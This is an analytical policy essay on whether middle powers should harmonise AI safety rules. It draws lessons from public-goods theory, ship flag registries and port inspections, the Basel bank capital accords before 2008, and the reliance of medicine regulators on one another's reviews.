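A public good is something that everyone can benefit from without reducing anyone else's benefit. Economists usually assumed that the amount available was the sum of what each person provided. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, as when a river floods a town through the lowest part of its wall. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution does, as when many laboratories look for a cure and only one has to find it.

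Suppose four countries protect against some AI risk at a level of 0.9, where 1 is complete protection, and a fifth protects at 0.2. The table shows the world's protection for each kind of good. For additive goods, it uses the average to keep all the values on the same scale.

| | Weakest-link | Best-shot | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| The weakest country improves to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
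| One strong country improves to 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| All five adopt a rule worth 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, which matters most for followership, a mediocre common rule triples protection if the risk is weakest-link but reduces it if the risk is either of the other kinds.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI safety work in roughly this way. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring are weakest-link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. A model that gives real help with making a biological weapon fits this description well. Technical breakthroughs, such as better ways to verify what a system will do, are best-shot. Finding a dangerous flaw is also best-shot, if the developer then fixes it for all its users. Additive risks include AI-written scams, since each country that catches more scammers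 reduces the total a little.

Many AI harms stay in the country where people use the system, and the case for convergence is much weaker for these. If employers in one country use a biased hiring tool, applicants there get protection of 0.2, but applicants elsewhere still get 0.9.

Real risks are often somewhere in between. In a 1985 correction to the paper, Hirshleifer describes intermediate cases in which contributions are weighted by rank, with the smallest counting most. If the weakest of the five countries counts for 60% and the others for 10% each, the world's protection is 0.48. Which countries belong in the calculation depends on the risk. A middle power with no rules and no large data centres is not a weak link for training frontier models, because nobody could train one there, but it could easily be one for the misuse of models that anyone can download.

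Hirshleifer's main result is somewhat reassuring. Free-riding reduces the supply of most public goods, but it is less of a problem for weakest-link goods because nobody can rely on others when the smallest contribution sets the total. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern, with the least free-riding on weakest-link goods and the most on best-shot ones. But the result assumes that everyone wants the good and that nobody profits from being the weak link. A government can profit if it collects taxes from a careless developer while most of the harm falls abroad.

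### Moving to weaker rules

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under weaker rules. It leads to a race to the bottom only if four conditions are met. First, a rule has to be costly enough for a company to care. Second, the company has to be able to serve the same customers from a country without the rule. Third, it has to move, or threaten to move convincingly enough that its government loosens the rule. Finally, other governments have to loosen their rules in response.

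AI companies can often manage the second step because they can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. They may not need to move at all. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists cheaper responses to heavy duties, such as reducing formal exposure to a rule without reducing the harm, or passing the risk to downstream users.

Identical laws don't necessarily prevent arbitrage either. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers will shop around for the sandbox that seems least strict, although the same Act governs all of them. Middle powers that copied the Act word for word could similarly compete for developers by enforcing it less strictly.

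Much of the evidence that AI companies would leave comes from the companies themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes OpenAI's warning that arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and industry testimony about founders leaving for the United States and Dubai. Such claims are weak evidence because companies benefit if governments believe them. Even if the companies would stay, their warnings can lead governments to loosen rules as effectively as real departures would.

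### Ships and their flags

Shipping is a better test because shipowners have been able to choose their regulator for decades. A merchant ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered, and that country's government is mainly responsible for checking that the ship is safe. Open registries, also called flags of convenience, accept ships with foreign owners and earn fees from them. According to Transport Geography's *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020*, ships in open registries cost 12 to 27% less to run than those in traditional ones, mostly because their crews cost less.

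In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and bad safety management. Liberia's registry had earned fees from a ship whose oil washed up in France.

The Paris MoU, which coordinates port inspections in the region, traces its origins to the outcry over this spill. Several European maritime authorities had already drafted an agreement on working conditions aboard ships, and they replaced it with a broader one that also covered safety and pollution. Fourteen countries signed the new agreement in 1982, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, and 27 maritime authorities now take part. Their inspectors board foreign ships in port, check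 them against international conventions and detain those with serious defects. Flag states kept their own laws, and owners could still choose where to register their ships, but a ship carrying oil to Rotterdam had to pass inspection there.

Port inspections did not remove the differences between flags. *Flag states and safety* (2002) compared casualty rates for 1997 to 1999 and found that flags of convenience had a worse record than national flags or second registers. But flags of convenience varied widely, and the study concluded that the newer, faster-growing ones were the most likely to be bad. Nævestad (2016) also found higher risk under newer flags of convenience, but concluded that a ship's flag was only one of several risk factors. A plausible explanation for the higher risk is that a new registry has to attract owners, while an established one has a reputation to protect.

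The Paris MoU sorts flags into white, grey and black lists by their inspection records. In 2019 inspectors detained 2.2% of the white-listed ships they inspected, 7% of the grey-listed ones and 12% of the black-listed ones, according to IIMS's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2019 shows port state detention rate is down*. The lists therefore predict detentions fairly well, but these figures don't show how many of them the flag caused, because owners of badly maintained ships may seek out lax flags.

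ICS, the shipowners' trade association, says that open registries now hold most of the world's fleet and are among the best-performing flags. It credits international audits of flag states as well as port inspections. ICS isn't neutral, since its members own ships in these registries, but a simple race to the bottom would have left the largest open registries among the worst flags. Safety problems persist, however. Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reports detention rates of 4.25% in 2022, 3.81% in 2023 and 4.03% in 2024, all well above their level before the pandemic. It also reports a growing number of ships that fly the flag of a country that never registered them.

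The shipping evidence, which concerns minimum standards and who enforces them, suggests that countries can limit arbitrage by inspecting at the destination, without persuading every flag state to adopt the same law. This is encouraging for middle powers, because a developer can choose where to train its model but not where its customers live. But inspectors can hold a ship in port, whereas people can download a model or use it on a foreign server. A model used only abroad could also cause damage in France, and inspecting the models offered in France would not prevent it.

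### When trade raises standards

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that trade can make standards stricter. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, manufacturers met them in order to sell there, and Congress later tightened the national standard. German carmakers that already met US limits then supported stricter ones in Europe. Vogel called this the California effect, and Bradford's Brussels effect is a later version of the same idea. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the recent example of Apple, which switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

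These are rules about products, and a country can enforce them on anything sold within its borders. A rule about how a factory operates gives a company more reason to move, because it can make the same product elsewhere and ship it back. Economists have tested whether environmental rules drive industry to "pollution havens" abroad, with mixed results. Many early studies found little sign of it. Levinson and Taylor (2008) argued in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* that flaws in earlier methods had hidden the effect. They found that the US industries whose pollution-control costs rose most between 1977 and 1986 also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, though, the increase linked to these costs equaled only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

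AI safety rules can be product rules or factory rules. A duty to test a model before selling it in Canada is a product rule, and a company can't avoid it by moving its laboratory. A duty to secure the building where the company trains the model is more like a factory rule. Differences between countries are more dangerous for factory rules, particularly because renting computing power abroad is easier than moving a steel mill.

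### Five small markets, five different demands

Countries can also lose influence over a developer when each asks it for something different. Lancieri and colleagues describe regulation as a sequence of choices in which a government passes a rule, the company complies or evades, the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion, and the company may finally leave the market. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. If companies will withhold models from the EU, a much smaller market can't expect to make them comply by threatening to exclude them.

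Suppose a developer earns 10 from each of five countries, and each requires a different safety test that costs 12. The developer would lose money by complying in any of them, so it either leaves all five or refuses to comply and bets that they will back down. If the five agree on one test, the developer pays 12 once to keep 50, so it complies. The countries could even require a test that costs 40. They gain this power by agreeing on a test, which doesn't have to be the EU's or the US's.

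Acting together has its own risk, because a company that wants weak rules in five countries then has to win the argument only once. Lancieri and colleagues think the greatest danger is harmonisation on terms that companies have written for themselves.

### Duplicate paperwork and incomparable results

A developer that complies with every country's rules may still put too much staff time into reporting and too little into testing. Suppose a safety evaluation takes 10 months of staff time, and writing it up for a regulator takes another 2. With one common format, the total is 12 months. With 20 national formats, it is 50 months, of which only 10 go to testing. If the same scarce specialists do both jobs, some of the extra 38 months is time they would otherwise have spent on safety work.

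But the company might not have used those months for safety. It can also hire more lawyers, or have an AI model do much of the redrafting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises a broader version of this argument, in which every dollar spent on safety assessment is a dollar lost to building models. That version is an argument against having any rules, so replacing twenty rules with one wouldn't answer it. It is also less wasteful for twenty countries to require different tests than to require the same test in different formats, because a new test may find something the others missed.

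Differences in format do more damage when regulators try to combine evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that organisations can't compare their safety claims without a standard classification, because one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. A Kenyan regulator may therefore be unable to tell whether a safety case written for South Korea covers what it needs to know.

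Incident reports have the same problem. Suppose each of five countries normally has one AI incident of a certain kind a year, and a new model triples the rate. Each country then sees about three. Even at the normal rate, a country would see three or more in about 8% of years, so none of the five has much reason for alarm. If they count incidents in the same way and pool their reports, they see about 15 instead of the usual five. At the normal rate, a total that high would occur about once in 4,400 years.

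In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that organisations that perfect their emergency plans separately may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave gaps. Mengesha also cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets organisations understand each other's reports without first arguing about terms.

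Common formats should be easier to agree on than common levels of strictness. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces a table by the economist Scott Barrett that puts ship reflagging among the weakest-link problems, where enforcement is usually hard. Barrett has a separate category for goods that countries supply by all doing the same thing, such as standards for measuring time. These need enough countries to join but little enforcement afterwards, because a country gains nothing by using its own standard. Reporting formats for AI incidents seem to fall mostly into this second category.

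### How a weak rule can lower safety

Middle powers mostly regulate how companies use AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule of this kind can make products less safe than no rule would.

Their model has a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first brings safety to a level *a*, and the specialist then raises it to a final level *b*. Customers pay more for safer products, and the two companies share the revenue. In the simplest version, if *s* is the developer's share:

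- the developer's profit is *sb* − *a*²
- the specialist's profit is (1 − *s*)*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

The squared terms mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

With an even split and no regulation, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49. The developer no longer needs to spend anything on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.49 to stay in business and still makes a tiny profit if it does so alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and final safety falls to 0.49. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also bargain over their shares, and safety falls to the same level.

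The drop can be larger. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 can't lower safety. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, final safety doubles to 1 and both companies earn more than they did without regulation, because each can count on the other to meet its requirement.

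Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever the two companies share revenue and have costs of this form. They find similar effects in simulations where companies also invest in performance. But in the model, the regulator enforces its rule strictly, each company knows the other's costs, and customers can recognise and pay for safety. Real customers often can't tell how safe an AI system is, so developers may have less reason to invest in safety to begin with.

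The model also has only one regulator and no countries, so it can't show that differences between countries cause the problem. A developer could respond just as it does in the model if twenty middle powers all copied the same weak rule on AI uses, but it probably wouldn't redesign an AI model it sells worldwide if only one country adopted that rule. Different rules could also help each other. A strict EU duty on developers, combined with varied national rules on hospitals and employers, would resemble the version in which the regulator sets a minimum for both companies, as long as the EU duty changes the AI model that everyone receives.

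### Which differences do harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries can coordinate without identical regulations, but need to attend to the gaps that arise when AI is developed and used across borders. A difference between national rules is harmful if a company can use it to escape a safeguard that protects people in other countries, or if it prevents regulators from using each other's evidence. It is also harmful if companies can't obey both rules, for example because one country requires them to keep a record that another requires them to delete.

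Other differences are mostly harmless to the rest of the world. If one country makes employers tell applicants that an AI system screened them, and its neighbour only recommends this in guidance, the neighbour's applicants may be worse off, but nobody in the first country is. Lancieri and colleagues call such differences "benign fragmentation" and think it can work well when complying with each country's rules is cheap. Even different compute thresholds, such as South Korea's being higher than the EU's, do little harm if a developer sells the same model in both places and builds it to the stricter standard.

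A middle power can therefore close most of the harmful gaps by adopting a minimum standard for dangerous models and a common way to report results, while writing its own rules for AI in hiring, schools and hospitals. It would have to revisit this split as its industry changed. Light rules for a local AI company might be harmless while all its customers are at home, but not once the company releases a powerful model that people in other countries can download.

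## What did common capital rules do to banks before the 2008 crisis?

In 1988 banking supervisors from twelve countries agreed on a minimum capital standard for international banks, and most of the world later adopted it. In 2007 and 2008, banks in several of these countries lost huge sums on the same kinds of American mortgage securities, which the rules had let them hold with very little capital. Critics of harmonised regulation use this as their main example of a common rule spreading a mistake across countries. It is a good example, but a different rule from the one they usually blame probably caused most of the damage outside the United States.

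### What the accord required

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it doesn't have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. If a bank lends out $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and other lenders and $8 million from shareholders, it can lose up to $8 million and still repay everyone it owes. Shareholders often prefer the bank to have less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. A profit of $1 million is a 12.5% return on $8 million of capital, but a 25% return on $4 million.

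A country that demands more capital than its neighbours may therefore put its own banks at a disadvantage. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital but worried that they would lose out to foreign competitors. It passed a law encouraging regulators to seek an increase jointly with other countries, according to *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* (Miller, 2017). The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from rich countries, had a similar worry. Its members resolved to halt the erosion of capital standards, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*.

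The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), now known as Basel I, gave international banks until the end of 1992 to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Governments could require more. A loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted at half its value, and a loan to a rich country's government could count as zero.

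The Committee sent the accord to supervisors worldwide and encouraged them to apply it to their international banks. Virtually every country with such banks eventually did. The accord offered countries outside the Committee no formal reward for adopting it. A long-term loan to a bank based outside the OECD carried a 100% risk weight, compared with 20% for a bank based inside it, whether or not the borrowing bank's home country had adopted the accord.

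Outsiders had other reasons to join. Spain and Portugal belonged to the European Community, which was writing a parallel rule. Elsewhere, a bank that wanted to borrow or open a branch in London or New York had to convince people there that it was sound, and 8% was the figure they would recognise. Governments that adopted the accord for this reason were followers, unlike the twelve original countries, which had negotiated the rule themselves. The banks with the largest losses in 2008 came mostly from those twelve, so the crisis is better evidence about the effects of sharing a rule than about deferring to someone else's.

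### The same calculation in every bank

A mortgage-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on a large pool of mortgages. Banks usually divided the pool into layers, called tranches. The lower tranches took the first losses, so the top one could get the best credit rating, AAA. Later rules gave these top tranches a weight of only 20%.

| $100 million held as | Risk weight | Capital needed at 8% |
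|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $8 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
| AAA-rated mortgage securities | 20% | $1.6 million |

With $4 million of capital, a bank could hold either $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of AAA securities. Suppose that, after borrowing costs, it earns 1% a year on mortgages and 0.6% on the securities. It would make $1 million from the mortgages and $1.5 million from the securities, so it would earn more from the securities despite their lower rate. But a 1.6% fall in the value of the securities would wipe out its capital, while the mortgages would have to fall 4% to do the same. Any bank under the same weights, whether in New York, Frankfurt or Amsterdam, could reach the same answer by the same calculation.

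Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that common rules can increase the risk of a global crisis. If a rule steers banks everywhere towards one strategy, they all lose money together when that strategy fails. Romano made the same case in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), which also proposed a procedure for letting countries depart from the Basel rules.

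The low weight for mortgages was reasonable in 1988. The Committee chose it because home loans had "a very low record of loss in most countries", and it asked supervisors to apply it under strict criteria. Romano adds that influential members also wanted to protect lending to homeowners. By the mid-2000s, however, American lenders were making many subprime loans to people with poor credit, who could often repay only if rising house prices let them refinance. Rating agencies still gave AAA ratings to securities backed by these loans, so the capital requirement stayed the same while the risk grew.

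A shared standard is also slow to correct. Basel II, which replaced the accord, took almost six years to prepare. An AI law that puts only light duties on models below a fixed compute threshold could similarly go out of date if developers learned to produce dangerous capabilities with less computation.

Romano doesn't claim that banks would have behaved completely differently under different rules. Managers have their own reasons to copy each other, because investors rarely punish a manager for a loss that every rival has also made, and governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together. On this account, the shared risk weights gave managers already inclined to copy each other an obvious set of assets to hold. Romano also exempts some common rules, such as a simple leverage ratio, from the criticism. That ratio compares capital with total assets regardless of their supposed risk,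 so it gives banks no reason to prefer mortgages to other assets.

### Which rules were in force, and where?

The 1988 accord didn't include the 20% weight for AAA mortgage securities, so the usual account has a problem with dates. American regulators introduced the weight in the Recourse Rule, which they published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2001). It took effect in January 2002. The rule resembled the Basel Committee's draft of Basel II from earlier in 2001, but American regulators had been considering ratings-based requirements since 1994, five years before the Committee first proposed replacing Basel I.

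The Committee published Basel II in June 2004, but countries needed time to put it into law, and European banks could start using it only in 2007. US regulators were still proposing changes to their older rules in December 2006 (Federal Register, 2006). The boom in mortgage securities was nearly over by then, so the 20% weight can't explain most of what European banks had bought.

A less famous part of the 1988 accord fits the dates better. A bank's promise to lend generally carried a weight of zero if it lasted a year or less. Banks used these promises to support conduits, separate legal entities that bought long-term assets, including mortgage securities, with money borrowed from investors for about a month at a time. The bank guaranteed that investors would be repaid if the conduit couldn't find new lenders. Regulators treated this as help with a temporary shortage of cash and required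 little or no capital, although in practice the bank was also covering the risk that the assets would lose value.

In 2004, US regulators set the capital requirement for these guarantees at a tenth of what a bank would need if it held the same assets on its own books. For $100 million of AAA securities, a bank needed $160,000 of capital instead of $1.6 million.

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found 301 conduits with $1.24 trillion of short-term debt in January 2007. Sponsors outside the United States accounted for about 60% of it, including $204 billion from Germany and $196 billion from Britain. In August 2007 investors began refusing to renew their loans, and the market shrank by more than a third by December. The investors lost almost nothing, because the banks had to repay them. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68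 billion and $204 billion if the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15% of their value.

They also report that Spain and Portugal did not allow banks to save capital with these guarantees, and that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. This exception supports Romano's argument because it suggests that the treatment of guarantees mattered a great deal. But it also limits the argument, because it means that the accord didn't force any country to repeat the mistake. Neither Spain nor Portugal was among the twelve countries that wrote the accord, and both adopted the common minimum while being stricter about guarantees.

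### How much did the shared rules explain?

Low capital requirements alone do not seem to explain why banks held these securities, because most American banks under the same rules held few of them. Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, found that the median bank held less than 0.2% of its assets in highly rated tranches, while Citigroup, including its off-balance-sheet vehicles, held 10.7%, or about $201 billion. The best predictor of a bank's holdings was whether it created such securities itself. Some of the banks that did may have kept tranches to reassure buyers, and others may have been left with unsold tranches when the market collapsed.

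Erel and colleagues conclude that the simplest version of the capital-saving explanation is wrong. A subtler version remains possible, in which the banks that created securities also had the most to gain from saving capital. Miller found that large banks that created securities increased their holdings after the Recourse Rule. According to the Mercatus Center, those holdings rose on average from 0.24 times the banks' core capital at the end of 2001 to 1.04 times in late 2007, while the ratio for the smallest banks never exceeded 0.14. The timing fits the theory, but Miller doesn't claim to have shown that the rule caused the increase. Both studies cover only American banks, so they can test whether low weights attracted banks but not whether sharing the weights across countries made the crisis worse.

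The credit ratings may have mattered as much as the weights. If a cautious country had set its own weight of 30% for AAA securities, its banks would have needed $2.4 million of capital for each $100 million instead of $1.6 million, but they would still have relied on the same few agencies to decide which securities were AAA. Before the Recourse Rule, several people warned American regulators against relying on ratings, because banks paid for the ratings of their own securities and the agencies hadn't designed ratings for setting capital requirements. Regulators replied that investors' reliance on ratings kept the agencies honest, but reserved the right to override a rating. The agencies' errors were a correlated failure that countries could have shared even if their laws were quite different.

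Short-term funding then turned mortgage losses into a general panic. Investors couldn't tell which banks held the bad securities, so they stopped lending against many kinds of assets, including car loans whose borrowers showed no similar signs of trouble. Banks also stopped trusting each other. Different capital rules could have reduced a country's direct losses without protecting it from the freeze, because its banks would still have borrowed in these markets. In a lecture reported in Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, Romano said only that "maybe" the crisis would have stayed in the United States if banks elsewhere had not had the same incentives.

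National supervisors made mistakes of their own. International rules allowed American regulators to raise the capital requirement for subprime securities on their own, but, as Romano acknowledges, they had little political support for doing so because both parties wanted more people to own homes. American officials also underestimated the danger. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that he did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the rest of the economy.

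### Banks that did better under the same accord

Canada helped write the 1988 accord and gave mortgages the same low weight, but none of its large banks failed or needed public capital in the crisis. Its supervisor expected banks to hold capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets, instead of the accord's 8%, and normally limited their total assets to 20 times their capital. These stricter rules probably helped, as did a mortgage market with few subprime loans and government-backed insurance on many of the riskier mortgages. Canada's case therefore doesn't show how much the supervisor's rules contributed.

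Differences between banks mattered within countries too. *Appreciating diversity* (Ghosh, 2012) quotes the Bank of England's Andrew Haldane as saying that "finance became a monoculture" before the crisis. Haldane blamed this partly on Basel II's common rulebook and partly on the race for higher returns, which led savings cooperatives to become commercial banks and commercial banks to move into investment banking. The paper cites evidence that Italy's cooperative banks came through unharmed because they had avoided the securities that later turned bad. But being a cooperative was not enough to protect a bank, since France's cooperative groups lost heavily through their investment arms and Austria's through lending in Eastern Europe.

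The Dutch cooperative Rabobank was one of the ten largest sponsors of conduits, yet it came out of the crisis stronger without public money. Its conduit debt was 88% of its core capital, not far below Citigroup's 102%. But Rabobank had the highest ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets among those ten sponsors, and its largest conduit held commercial loans.

### Did the accord stop the race to cut capital?

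The Basel capital accord worked by its own measure. In September 1993 the Basel Committee announced that the G10 countries' international banks were meeting the minimum capital requirement. Without a common rule, some governments might well have let their banks keep competing with less capital, and those banks would have entered any crisis in a worse state.

But banks could meet the minimum by choosing assets with low weights or by moving assets into conduits. Acharya and colleagues found that the banks with the least equity relative to total assets were the most likely to use the guarantees that saved capital. The link to regulatory capital was much weaker, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that measure steady. Their figures for the largest sponsors in January 2007 show how far the two measures could diverge.

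| Bank | Core capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Citigroup | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| Rabobank | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| ABN Amro | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Barclays | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Deutsche Bank | 8.5 | 1.5 |

Deutsche Bank and Bank of America looked almost equally safe by Basel's risk-weighted measure, though Bank of America had about four times as much capital for each dollar of assets. Accounting differences explain some of this gap, because European banks reported derivatives in a way that made their total assets look larger. American banks also had to meet a national leverage ratio. Miller cites several studies in which simple leverage measures predicted banks' risk or share returns better than risk-weighted measures did. The accord seems to have stopped banks from competing on the published ratio but left them able to compete in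 ways it didn't measure.

The leverage ratio did not prevent a crisis in the United States, and it did not cover firms such as Lehman Brothers in the same way. But it gave regulators a second measure with different weaknesses. In 2010 the Committee published Basel III, which added a leverage ratio to the international standard, along with higher capital requirements and rules on short-term funding.

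### Spain's departure from the common rules

From July 2000, Spain's central bank also made banks set money aside for loan losses during good years, before borrowers had missed any payments. The accord did not require this rule, which was called dynamic provisioning. Suppose a bank's loans lose 1% of their value a year on average, but only 0.2% in a good year and 2.5% in a bad one. Under ordinary accounting, the bank deducts roughly the actual loss from each year's profit. Under a simplified version of the Spanish rule, it deducts 1% in a good year and puts the extra 0.8% into a fund. After three good years the fund holds 2.4%, more than enough to cover the 1.5% by which losses in a bad year exceed the average.

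*Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina, 2017) compared Spanish banks that the rule had affected to different degrees. During the crisis, companies whose banks had built up larger funds kept more of their credit and workers. During the boom, the rule did little to restrain borrowing by companies, because companies could switch to banks it affected less.

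The rule did not stop Spain's property boom, and the funds were much too small for the losses that followed. In 2012 Spain borrowed about €41 billion from other eurozone countries to rescue its banks. The comparison between banks suggests that the crisis would have been somewhat worse without the rule, but a government that looked only at the rescue might have dismissed the rule as a failure.

Like Spain's rule, Basel III's countercyclical capital buffer is meant to make banks build up protection while credit is growing and use it when the boom ends. Spain's rule used a formula and reduced banks' reported profits, whereas the Basel buffer is an extra capital requirement that national authorities raise or lower at their discretion. The Basel Committee could draw on Spain's experience when it designed the buffer, but after 2008 it had many other reasons to want one, so Spain's influence is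 hard to measure.

Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, welcomed Basel III as a step towards safer banks but complained that it ignored how similar banks had become. Basel III does allow some variety between countries, though, because its countercyclical buffer lets two governments require different amounts of capital in the same year if one has a housing boom and the other doesn't.

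## What happened when medicine and aircraft regulators relied on each other?

The Basel accord gave countries a common rule, but each supervisor still examined its own banks. Medicine and aircraft regulators often share the examination too, with one authority studying a product and others accepting all or part of its assessment. This saves a great deal of expert work, but if the first authority misses a dangerous flaw, the others may miss it too, however good their rules are.

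### Thalidomide in 46 countries

In 1957 the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it went on sale in 46 countries. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that advertisements called it completely safe until November 1961. That month the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a wave of babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and the company withdrew it. By then it had harmed more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*.

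The United States largely escaped the harm thalidomide caused. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an American company's application to sell the drug. The law then allowed the company to start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete. She then read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the letter reported that patients who took thalidomide for months felt tingling in their feet and then their hands. Kelsey asked the company to show that the drug was safe despite this, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. It had already given sample tablets to more than a thousand American doctors, so some American children were harmed too.

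The harm in other countries is hard to attribute to following Germany, because there was hardly a German verdict to follow. Neither West Germany nor Britain required a company to satisfy a regulator that a new drug was safe before selling it. Canada did review new drugs, and it let the same American company sell thalidomide from April 1961 until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal. A country that had copied the FDA's decision would have kept the drug off its market. The case therefore shows the value of having a sceptical reviewer somewhere, but it offers much less evidence about the drawbacks of relying on one.

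Kelsey's caution also worked partly by luck. She was worried about nerve damage in adults, and the delay lasted long enough for a much worse harm to appear in countries that already used the drug. Americans learned from the suffering of children in those countries, as in the models of policy experimentation, though nobody had planned an experiment.

*Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* credits William McBride as well as Lenz with noticing the harm. McBride worked in Australia, which had imported the drug. Even if their own government never reviewed a product, doctors who watch for harm after it goes on sale can thus protect people abroad.

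### Borrowed reviews for small agencies

Most governments now require a review before a medicine goes on sale, but many can't do it well. About 30% of national medicines regulators lack the capacity for their core functions, according to *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices*, a paper on South Africa's attempt to shorten its reviews. In *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021), the World Health Organization recommends reliance as a general principle, meaning that regulators should use other authorities' work wherever possible. That lets them concentrate on jobs that nobody abroad can do for them, such as watching for side effects, checking the medicines on sale and inspecting local factories.

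Reliance as WHO defines it is stricter than followership. An authority gives "significant weight" to a foreign assessment but still makes its own decision, and *Reliance into Action* stresses that the authority remains accountable for the result. The same paper explains how regulators can use European Medicines Agency documents in this way, so a relying authority can read the agency's reasons as well as its decision.

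Suppose a small agency has 2,000 days of reviewers' time a year and 40 new medicines to consider. A full review takes 200 days. An abridged review, in which reviewers check a foreign assessment and consider whether it applies to local patients, takes 30. The agency could do abridged reviews of all 40 medicines in 1,200 days. If it did only full reviews, it would finish 10 that year and leave 30 waiting, and patients can die from delays to good medicines as well as from bad ones.

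But the agency also repeats the lead authority's mistakes. If one in 100 medicines that the lead authority approves has a serious flaw it missed, the small agency will approve one such medicine every two and a half years, and so will every other country that relies on the same authority.

Ten such agencies could do better by dividing the work. If each fully reviewed a different four of the 40 medicines and gave the other 36 an abridged review, it would need 1,880 days, which it has. Every medicine would then get a second full review. If those reviews caught half of the flaws that the lead authority had missed, a flawed medicine would get into all ten countries only once in five years.

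Regulators have built several joint schemes, though none divides the work in exactly this way. The East African scheme aims to build enough trust for its members to rely on each other's decisions, according to *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities*. Southern African countries also share review work, and *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* examines a scheme that assesses medicines centrally for small states. A central office saves even more time than taking turns, but its mistakes can affect every member state if nobody there checks its work.

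The clearest benefit so far is speed. By late 2025, 41 authorities had joined a WHO procedure that lets them use WHO's existing assessments to register diagnostic tests. WHO reported that they had registered 38 products in an average of 71 days, against a target of 90. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries*, on southern Africa, also describes reliance as drastically reducing the time a medicine takes to reach patients. But approval times are a poor measure of safety, because a regulator that approved everything immediately would have the shortest approval times. To test safety, researchers would have to compare how often relying and independent authorities later withdrew products, but serious withdrawals are rare.

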